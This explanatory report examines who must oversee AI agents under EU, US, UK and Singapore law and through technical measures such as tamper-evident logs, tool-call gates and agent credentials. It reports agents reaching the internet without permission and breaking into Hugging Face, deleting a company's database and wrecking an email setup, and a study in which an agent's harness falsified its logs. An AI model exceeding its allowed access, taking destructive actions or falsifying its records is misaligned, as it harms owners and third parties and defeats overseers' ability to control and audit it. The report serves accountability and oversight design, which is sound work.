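- The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
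- If the product was defective and the damage is of a typical kind, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these. But courts can order disclosure only of evidence that still exists, so the woman may be unable to get a log that the model provider deleted on schedule. The directive and the AI Act reinforce each other on logging. One of the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, gives an example of a safety breach that can lead a court to presume a defect: a product that lacks a legally required logging function. A company that leaves out such logs to save money may find it much harder to defend itself.

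The directive defines a product broadly, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost data that they did not use for work. It does not cover the retailer's $60,000 loss or PocketOS's deleted database. It also does not cover a leaked address, unless the leak caused one of the listed kinds of damage. The directive exempts free software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude many user-run agents.

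It does not create an oversight duty either, although the prospect of paying compensation should encourage monitoring for the kinds of damage that lead to claims. For other harm, people mostly depend on contracts and national negligence law, because the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes that courts shift liability from users towards developers as agents become more autonomous. Its five levels of autonomy resemble CoSAI's scale of independence, but they concern liability and draw on British law for self-driving vehicles.

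The idea is appealing because it matches liability to control, but customers partly choose how autonomous their agents are. A retailer that switches off an approval gate makes its agent more autonomous, and it would be odd to reward it by moving the liability to the vendor. The comparison with cars is more convincing for private users who cannot change how a product works.

### Can people oversee an agent as the Act expects?

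Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act was written for a different kind of technology. Article 14 calls for overseers to monitor a system, notice anomalies and, if necessary, halt it "in a safe state". But an agent may act too fast for anyone to follow, as PocketOS's did, and some actions are irreversible.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to reconcile the article with agents. They argue that people can oversee an agent before it acts by setting its rules and values, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. Afterwards, they inspect what it did and revise the rules. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's email. If she approved every message, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but if she looked only at monthly patterns, she could miss a breach of confidence.

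For the instalment agent, such oversight might mean a fixed maximum loan, automatic referral of unusual applications to a person, and a weekly review of a sample. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A missing loan limit would be a failure of specification, while a sample that nobody reviewed would be a failure of inspection.

Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the agent to work must answer for the result even if they were not at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions. This obligation is moral and does not by itself require them to pay compensation.

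Rules set in advance can miss the situation that matters, and Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about emergency switches that depend on predefined triggers. Regular inspection helps with a slow error such as late refunds, because someone can correct the rules after the first bad week, but it helps much less when the first error deletes a database. Baum and colleagues accept that people must still be able to intervene while the agent runs, so their proposal supplements a stop button.

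Deployers are closest to what an agent does, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the law does not clearly oblige them to put in place the oversight measures a provider must specify. They read the deployer's duty to monitor as little more than watching, and suspending use when a risk arises. This may understate Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It also lets them decide how to organise their staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures, which presupposes that they will carry them out. Much therefore depends on how good the instructions are. A vendor that wrote only "monitor as appropriate" would leave the retailer with almost nothing to follow.

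Agent providers have a similar difficulty with the companies that supply their models. Gardhouse and colleagues think the documents that model providers must supply are not detailed enough for hands-on oversight. They also point out that the companies that supply an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to secure their help. The new fines make the written agreement harder to ignore, but an agreement to exchange information would not oblige a payment company to delay a suspicious transfer.

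The problem of many hands complicates incident reporting. Under the Act, providers have to report once they establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues expect causal links to be hard to find when several companies hold the evidence. The lower threshold helps somewhat, but a provider that sees only its own part of the runtime may still not realise that it has something to report.

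The 2026 amendments strengthen the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose model and software come from the same company or corporate group. It can inspect that company's premises, demand an explanation of the system, and order it to retain any data needed for an investigation, though such an order cannot recover data the company has already deleted. A national authority would still supervise the retailer's own conduct as a deployer, so the retailer and a vendor that built both the model and the agent might have to answer to different regulators about the same decision.

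The AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025, and it offered technical specialists far lower pay than AI companies do. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that it could at least combine the information companies already report to find patterns across several agents. Individuals can complain to the authorities, but the Act gives them no right to sue for a breach of it, so a customer whose complaint leads to no action has to rely on another law.

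## How do American, British and Singaporean rules place the duty?

American law mostly determines duties after harm occurs, whereas the AI Act sets them in advance. People who are harmed sue, and a court decides what each company should have done. Britain and Singapore rely more on regulators and guidance. In all three countries, the firm that deploys an agent is usually accountable for it but often has no right to the records that would show what went wrong.

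### An excuse that California removed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Since 1 January 2026, the section it added to state law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, has barred such defendants from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If the refund agent emails a Californian customer's address to a stranger and the customer sues, the retailer therefore cannot argue in its defence that the agent did this by itself.

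Those three verbs probably cover the model provider as well as the retailer, but probably not a payment company that only carries out an agent's requests.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much others were at fault. The retailer could therefore argue that an update to the model caused the leak and that the model provider is partly to blame.

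Foreseeability leaves the most room for argument. AB 316 forbids the defense that the agent did it, but not the similar defense that nobody could have known it would. By Thompson's standard for ignorance, this second defense gets weaker with every public incident.

AB 316 also doesn't create an oversight duty. The customer still needs a legal claim, most obviously negligence. Under existing law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or person. A court might decide that ordinary care included reading the agent's log, but the retailer would learn this only after the leak.

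A negligence claim would help the retailer itself much less. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses when the two sides have a contract, so the retailer would probably have to rely on its contract with the model provider to recover any of the $60,000 in late refunds.

### When the vendor is the employer's agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on somebody else's behalf and under their control. A company that supplies software can be an agent in this sense, but the software itself can't. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how being an agent can make a vendor answerable for decisions its customers handed over to it.

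Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and got none of them. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, and Workday replied that it was not the employer.

In July 2024 the judge let the main discrimination claims continue. American discrimination statutes treat an employer's agents as employers too, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. By contrast, the judge reasoned, an employer that filters applicants in a spreadsheet has not delegated the decision to the spreadsheet's maker. If vendors such as Workday were exempt, employers could hand over their hiring to them and leave rejected applicants with much less chance of a remedy.

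In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

A vendor that hosts a recruitment agent and lets it reject people is in much the same position as Workday. A model provider that returns text to an employer's own program looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet, although the comparison is weaker if the program does whatever the text recommends. Either way, the employer remains liable for its own conduct. The ruling depends on statutes that expressly mention agents, so it would not help anyone recover late refunds.

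### The suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing other people's systems without permission.

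That statute lets the owner of a computer sue, but Hugging Face had not sued. LASST instead uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which a plaintiff can challenge a business practice that breaks some other law. LASST must show that it was injured itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible.

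The complaint cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI could reply that the section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and that the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

Even if AB 316 applies, LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Actual knowledge of this break-in looks hard to prove, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it ended. Wilful blindness may be easier to prove, because OpenAI resumed its tests even though its staff had found agents reaching the internet without permission. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards.

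LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. The statute already forbids this, but a judge can punish a company for disobeying an order, so OpenAI would have a forum to answer to. The order would not decide who at OpenAI has to act on a warning. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

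Government lawyers have also taken action, though not always because of the break-in. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state brought in June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

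According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions, gave it authority and controlled the evidence. When control of the runtime is divided, these may be three different companies. Ferguson's remarks do not bind a court, but the FTC can demand documents from all the companies it investigates, a power that a retailer with a faulty agent lacks.

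### A task banks can hand over and a duty they can't

Banks have been subject to a stricter rule for much longer. A bank can pay another company to do a task, but it remains responsible to its regulators for how that company does it. Three federal regulators, including the OCC, restated this in joint guidance in 2023. The $80 million penalty against Capital One fits this rule, since moving data to Amazon's cloud did not relieve the bank of its duty to assess the risks.

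Under the guidance, the bank assesses the supplier before signing, negotiates terms on audits and access to information, monitors the supplier's work, and plans how to end the contract. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets regulators examine certain services directly at the supplier, as if the bank were performing them itself.

If a bank hired a vendor to host an agent that refunds card fees, the bank would still be responsible to the OCC for overseeing the agent. It could pay the vendor to monitor the agent, but it would have to check that the vendor did so. Keeping the duty with the bank avoids the shared accountability in CoSAI's framework, because the regulator knows from the start whom to question.

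The weakness is that a small bank lacks the bargaining power to rewrite a large cloud provider's contract. The 2023 guidance recognises this and tells such a bank to work out what it is giving up and whether it can accept the risk. Sometimes the only sound decision would be not to use the service, but that is hard to recommend to a board when the bank's competitors already use it.

### Britain's four regulators

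On 30 October 2026, four British regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act on an individual's behalf. The regulators are the CMA (competition and consumer protection), the FCA (finance), the ICO (data protection) and Ofcom (communications), which cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The statement covers their current work, plans to collaborate and how existing law applies to these agents, according to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

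The CMA's guidance is more direct for a retailer. As it stood in May 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* told businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies it. If the refund agent wrongly turned away British customers whose kettles had arrived broken, the retailer could not refer them to the agent's vendor instead.

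The CMA can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so a retailer with sales of £5 million could face a fine of £500,000. Under the contract terms described earlier, the retailer could recover no more than a year's fees from its model provider.

The comparison with an employee is clear and easy to apply, but it overstates the retailer's control. An employer can ask a clerk why they refused a refund, retrain them and watch the next ten calls. The retailer can't do the same with the vendor's loop. The guidance suggests that businesses use it when discussing compliance with their suppliers, which is sensible but leaves the supplier free to refuse.

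Personal agents raise a different problem because the user is a private individual, not a business. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for overseeing their dots. British law lets courts disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts, so such a clause might not protect a vendor if ordinary users had no realistic way to oversee the agent.

In finance, individuals can also be held responsible. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. British financial firms, unlike shops that only sell goods, must assign defined responsibilities to named senior managers. The FCA can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This is close to Thompson's proposal for named overseers, except that an outside authority can impose the consequences.

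The ICO has also made enquiries about AI developers' tests with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes an ICO director saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries were continuing in October, and the ICO had not found anyone in breach. It has also asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

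The regulators know that their responsibilities overlap. In March 2026 they published the DRCF discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI*, which does not set policy. The law firm Ashurst highlights the paper's warning about accountability being split among model providers, system providers and deployers. Ashurst adds the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data on a streaming service, which could concern all four regulators. Unless they agree which of them acts first, a company might face four sets of questions, or each regulator might assume another was handling the case.

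The four regulators also depend on what companies choose to tell them. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore also criticises the government for not publishing a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A benefits office that receives a claim from someone's agent is a tool host, and at present it has to decide for itself whether to trust the request.

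### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. In it, the authority asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly.

The framework divides the work inside the organisation by role. Senior decision-makers set the agent's goals and limits, product and security teams build and protect it, and users follow the rules for using it. The organisation's contracts with outside suppliers should specify who does what. The framework also recommends human approval before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data.

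For a firm designing an agent, this is more practical than the British regulators' joint statement. But as with CoSAI's layers, a supplier that prefers its standard terms can ignore it.

Singapore's data protection statute is binding and much stricter. An organisation has the same obligations for personal data that another company processes for it as for data it processes itself. If a vendor's agent leaks a customer's address, the retailer is therefore in nearly the same position as a bank with a careless supplier.

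### A right to the records?

All these rules make it harder for a deploying firm to blame its supplier or its software. They differ much more in whether they help the firm find out what happened:

| Rule | Who has to answer | Right to another company's records |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | None in the section itself; a party can demand evidence once there is a lawsuit |
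| US guidance for banks | The bank | The bank should negotiate access; regulators can examine some suppliers |
| British consumer law, as the CMA explains it | The business that uses the agent | None |
| British data protection law | The company that decides how and why to use the data | Yes, against a company that processes the data for it |
| British rules for financial firms | The firm and its senior managers | Yes, for important work that the firm outsources |
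| Singapore's framework for agents | The organisation that deploys the agent | Whatever the contract provides |

American litigation can force a company to disclose a lot. In *Mobley*, the judge ordered Workday to list the employers that had switched on certain AI features, which applicants could hardly have found out for themselves. But disclosure comes late and costs money. A retailer that could recover at most $6,000 from its model provider would rarely pay lawyers to obtain the provider's logs, and by then the provider may have deleted them.

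Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers the documents they needed to assess those systems. The state postponed the law and replaced it in 2026, so the 2024 text does not establish what deployers there can demand now. Even with such documents, a deployer could not tell from a system's general behavior why an agent made a particular decision.

The British rules for financial firms go furthest. A firm that outsources important work must ensure that it, its auditors and the regulator can access the relevant data. A supplier that wants banks as customers has to agree to this, so even a small bank gets a term it could not have negotiated alone.

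British data protection law, like EU law, does something similar for ordinary businesses. A company that processes personal data on a retailer's behalf must allow audits and give the retailer the information needed to show that it is meeting its obligations. The retailer's right to information covers how the company handles the data, but may not extend to why a model chose an action. The British retailer can therefore demand information from a model provider that processes data for it if the refund agent leaks an address. But if the agent wrongly refuses a hundred refunds, the retailer has to answer to the CMA using its own logs and whatever else the provider agreed to share.

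## Can technical measures show who did what and let someone intervene?

A right to another company's records is of little use if that company can rewrite them. The retailer's own log has the same weakness because it is a file on the retailer's servers. An engineer who had deleted the 90-day limit could also edit the log entry that shows the deletion.

Engineers can make such edits visible, link an agent's action to a person or an account, and stop some actions before they take effect. These measures depend on a particular party installing the right system, and they still require trusting somebody.

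### A log that reveals tampering

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text almost certainly changes the code. In a *hash chain*, each log entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

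Here eᵢ is the text of entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that is too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy rule shows the same effect. The toy rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain below starts from 1.

| Entry | Refund | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
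| 1 | $40 | 7 × 1 + 40 = 47 | 47 |
| 2 | $310 | 7 × 47 + 310 = 639 | 57 |
| 3 | $25 | 7 × 57 + 25 = 424 | 36 |

Suppose someone changes the $310 refund to $31. The second hash should now be 69, and anyone who repeats the sum will see that the log still has 57. If the forger corrects it to 69, the third hash is wrong, because it should now be 23. (Under the toy rule, a refund of $407 would also give 57 and go unnoticed. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256.)

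The company that runs the agent's loop has to install the chain, but it can also defeat the chain by changing the $310 entry and recalculating every hash that follows. The new log would be consistent, so only someone outside the company who had already noted the original final hash, 36, could detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that addresses this by letting firms copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

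People who run agents on their own computers have the same difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log for such machines that handled a typical action in under 1.3 milliseconds. The log prevents an agent from altering its own history, but an administrator of the machine could rebuild the whole log. With this log, MJ Rathbun's operator could have checked what the agent did, but Shambaugh would have had little reason to trust a copy of it.

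A chain also cannot show that its end is missing. If the third entry is lost, the first two still give 47 and 57. Shaw deliberately produced this failure by letting a database confirm entries before saving them to disk. When the database crashed, it lost seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still passed the check.

A hash chain also cannot show an event that nobody logged. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the program behind a coding agent falsify its own log. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

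### A second record

People often fail to notice that an agent's record has been altered, even when they read it carefully. Dai and colleagues had twenty people examine agents' records, with three people reading each one. By majority vote, the readers recognised only 37 per cent of the altered records.

Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. The researchers put a logging program between the agent's loop and the model, and also logged the processes and file changes on the agent's machine. They then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two accounts. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

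The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault nobody had planted. Dai and colleagues found no outside record of this kind in any of the 16 agent frameworks they examined.

Whoever keeps the second record could also falsify it. In this test, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the researchers' log exactly. A provider that has kept the calls can therefore act as an outside witness.

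The payment company keeps a second record of the retailer's refunds. If the retailer compared the two records every night, it would find any refund that its program had failed to log. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends naming a second record-keeper for every type of consequential action. The comparison would not reveal the late refunds, however, because both records would show that the retailer had paid them.

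### What the log has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that a record must meet five conditions before anyone can judge an agent's action from it:

| Condition | Question for the auditor | In the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Each entry gives the order, the amount and the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Refused requests, retries and approvals appear too |
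| Policy checkability | Did the agent break a rule? | Each entry gives the order date, which the 90-day rule needs |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The refund leads back to the agent, the stored favour and the engineer's edit |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A hash chain or digital signature reveals changes |

Firms can easily lose policy checkability. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant log entry lacks a fact that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. For example, a log of refunds without order dates could be complete and unaltered but still not show which refunds were late. The retailer could look up the dates in its order database, but an outside auditor might not have access to it.

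To find out how common such gaps are, Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that accept the model's input without checking it. A project could fix all 617 weaknesses and still keep a useless log, so this is indirect evidence, as they acknowledge.

They also tested what investigators could recover without logs. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, it succeeded only 21.51 to 24.45 per cent of the time, which is far too low to assign blame. Whoever controls the model's output has to install the method in advance, and it identifies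 only the agent, not the person who instructed it.

Nian and colleagues built the tools behind all these results themselves, and they have not yet audited a working system from start to finish. Their conclusion that no agent system can be accountable without such records is slightly overstated, because the retailer's directors could still dismiss a manager for failing to keep a log.

### Stopping an action before it happens

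The party that runs the loop can put a gate between the model's request and the tool. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

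A gate like this could have held the deletion of PocketOS's database, but only if somebody had written a rule that covered deletions.

The gate may break down, so someone must decide in advance what happens if it does. In the system that Shaw tested, the gate has to save each decision before announcing it. If it can't save a decision, the agent's program either refuses the tool call or runs it and records that it was unchecked. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no announced decision missing from the log.

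The default is to run the call, so customers who never look at the setting get the weaker protection, as happened when Snowflake made a second login check optional. Refusing the call also has a drawback. If the database failed during a January sale, the retailer's customers would get no refunds until somebody repaired it.

Shaw also warns auditors not to assume that a recorded action ran. The log included 287 requests that never received an answer and 4,548 decisions that arrived after the agent's program had stopped waiting. The retailer would again need the payment company's record to learn whether a refund went through.

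The same system lets an operator immediately switch off a single agent or tool. The retailer could give its support clerk a switch for the refund tool alone, so the clerk would no longer have to find the right engineer first.

### A credential with two names

A log may show what an agent did but not on whose behalf. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), points out that services often record an agent's action as if the user had performed it.

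A credential can name both the user and the agent. The agent sends its own credential and the user's access token to an authorisation server, the system that issues such tokens. The server returns a new token with one field for the user and another for the agent, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. The tool host can then check and log both names. In the case where an employee shared an agent with a colleague who had no access to patient records, the token would have named the colleague, so the records system could have refused the request.

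Whoever runs the authorisation server, which at the retailer might be the IT department, can withdraw the agent's access without affecting the user's. If the retailer's staff and agent had separate credentials at the payment company, either company could stop the agent's refunds without stopping the staff's. However, a revoked token may keep working until it expires if the tool host checks only its signature. South recommends cancelling a retired agent's current credentials and deleting its identity from every connected system.

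*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which people keep access to a shared agent as long as one independent permission remains valid. This is convenient for a team, but in an emergency someone needs the power to cancel every permission at once.

The agent's developer, the authorisation server and the tool host must all support these credentials, and the developer and host must trust the server. An intruder who stole the server's signing key could put any names on a token. The group that read the State Department's email similarly forged tokens with Microsoft's key.

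Cooperation is easiest within one organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts that case with environments that several organisations govern together and with the open internet, where a deploying firm has the least control. *AI Identity* reports that there is still no standard format for recording a chain of delegations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this subject for the US standards agency NIST, but it was only a draft in February 2026.

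Credentials can also make approvals more reliable. Zhao imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of certain emails. The agent's chat window records a click approving one such email, but the authorisation server has no permission covering that email. The click proves only that someone using the account pressed a button. If Ash, the agent that destroyed its owner's email setup, had needed a permission from Chris's account, Natalie's two confirmations would have had no effect.

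Even a properly recorded permission does not show what the person understood. South expects users to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex.

### Finding the account behind an agent

Credentials identify only agents whose owners choose to use them. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose owner nobody could find, Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the agent to an account:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
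2. That body puts a marker where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference number in a message, and notes the time.
3. The agent sends the text to its model, and the model provider logs the call.
4. The authorised body asks providers to search their logs from around that time.
5. A provider that finds matches ranks them. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or report the matches to the authorised body.

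GitHub's abuse team might have found MJ Rathbun's operator by putting a marker in a comment on the agent's code. The team would have had to ask several providers, because the operator kept switching between them.

In tests without deliberate evasion, the search found every exact marker that reached the model intact. But ordinary software can garble a marker on the way, as when speech recognition mishears a reference number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers that depend on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with particular topics and habits of speech. They planted five such features at a time and counted a match if the search detected at least three of them in a conversation, or four in the other settings:

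| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9 per cent | 10.6 per cent |
| Conversations | 96.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent |

These error rates matter because a provider has to search many unrelated conversations. If 1,000 conversations took place around the right time and only one involved the agent, the search would probably find it but would also wrongly flag about 15 others. A stricter setting cut the false matches to about two in 1,000 but found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. A match therefore gives a provider good reason to review an account, though it is weak grounds for closing it.

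The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model and reads the planted text, and the provider keeps logs and searches them honestly. It can't trace someone who runs a model on their own computer. A determined operator can also disguise incoming text, which reduced detection to about 19 per cent in one test, but this can remove details that the agent needs.

Account holders have to trust the authorised body as well as the provider, since a government could use the same search to find out who runs an agent that criticises it. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis and to record each one. The provider runs the search internally, so the authorised body never sees unrelated conversations.

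### Putting a number on responsibility

An investigator who knows what each party did still has to decide how much responsibility each one bears. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating each party's share of responsibility. Provenance here means a record, kept while the agent works, that shows how each component and the party behind it contributed to the outcome.

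A party's causal contribution is the difference it made to the probability of the harm:

contribution = P(harm, as things happened) − P(harm, without that party's relevant decisions)

A responsibility function then gives each party a share between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

- *Proportionality:* a party's share is proportional to its contribution, but is zero if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm.
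- *Completeness:* the parties' shares and a residual share for institutions add up to 1.
- *Non-evasion:* a party that contributed to a harm it could have foreseen gets more than zero.

The residual belongs to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards, certification or compensation schemes, and failed to do so.

Suppose the chance of a month of late refunds was 90 per cent as things stood. If the retailer had kept its 90-day limit, the chance would have been 10 per cent, and if the provider had not updated the model, it would have been 70 per cent. The retailer's contribution is then 0.8 and the provider's 0.2. The payment company's is zero, assuming that any other payment company would have accepted the same valid requests. If the retailer and the provider could both have foreseen the harm, their shares must be in the ratio of four to one:

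| Institutions | Retailer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Every row satisfies all three conditions. The conditions fix the ratio between the two companies' shares but not the size of the residual, so both companies would have a reason to blame the regulator. If a court used these shares to divide the $60,000 loss, the provider would owe $12,000 under the first row and $6,000 under the last.

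The formula also fails when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the harm. If the deleted limit and the model update would each have caused all the late refunds, removing just one changes nothing. The formula then gives both companies a contribution of zero and assigns all the responsibility to institutions. Hart and Honoré's test of causation, which Thompson uses, avoids this result.

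Hu and colleagues also score each party on several dimensions, such as law, standards and professional practice, and combine the scores using weights. Suppose the provider scores 0.1 on law and 0.5 on standards. Equal weights would give it a share of 0.3, but a weight of 0.8 on law would reduce it to 0.18.

Hu and colleagues leave the weights to "domain-specific governance" and want the parties to record them before the agent goes into use. It is hard to say who would set the weights for a refund agent. If they were set in the contract, the provider would probably write them, as it writes the other terms. A regulator would be more independent, but it would have to defend a choice between values that people disagree about. Hu and colleagues reply that publishing the weights at least lets people see that choice and contest it.

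Hu and colleagues' experiments support only part of their proposal. A monitoring program learned to predict from an agent's early actions whether a task would fail. For example, one kind of badly chosen web search, typically about a quarter of the way through a task, signalled a 51 per cent risk of failure. Such a warning is useful to someone who might step in, but it does not show how much each party contributed to the failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search to a developer who had not set limits on what the agent could look up, but this is their judgement rather than a result of the calculation.

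### Privacy, cost and the missing duty

More detailed logs contain more personal data about customers. *aiAuthZ* reduces this privacy risk by encrypting the details of each entry and erasing them after a set period. The hash chain covers only codes calculated from those details, so auditors can still verify it after the erasure and see that each decision was made. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts entries by default and lets a firm disclose them one at a time. But if the retailer erases an order date along with a customer's name, an auditor can't use the log alone to check that refund against the 90-day rule. Nian and colleagues say they have not established which privacy methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

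The computing load would be a bigger problem for a busy platform than for a shop. On a laptop, Shaw's system sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, and saving the log entry took about 45 per cent of the server's time on each decision. The second record that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. For the retailer, staff time would probably cost more than computing, because staff would have to write the gate's rules, compare the logs and answer the alerts.

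Even a perfect record would not establish who should have acted. Suppose the log shows that the support clerk opened the conversation about the five-month-old kettle on 2 October and closed it two minutes later. The directors would know the clerk had a chance to notice the refund, but not whether reporting it was part of the clerk's job. Zhao accepts that checking a claim against the records does not settle a person's intent or legal responsibility.

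Software can enforce a duty once somebody has assigned it. The gate could hold every refund over $200 until a named supervisor approved it, and pass the request to a deputy if the supervisor didn't reply within an hour. The log would show who had failed to respond, but the retailer would first have to choose the supervisor and give them time to do the job.

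## Which rule for assigning the oversight duty works best?

No single manager is in charge of the retailer, the model provider and the payment company, so a contract, a law or a court has to supply the rule that divides the oversight duty between them. Most proposals amount to one of five:

- *Own-part rule:* each party oversees the parts of the runtime that it controls, and nothing else.
- *Deploying-firm rule:* the deploying firm oversees the whole agent, including the parts that other companies run.
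- *Cheapest-preventer rule:* the duty to prevent a harm falls on the party that can do so at the lowest cost.
- *Joint-liability rule:* anyone the agent harms can claim full compensation from any party at fault, and the parties then settle their shares among themselves.
- *Named-overseer rule:* before the agent starts work, the parties name one overseer and give it access to the others' records.

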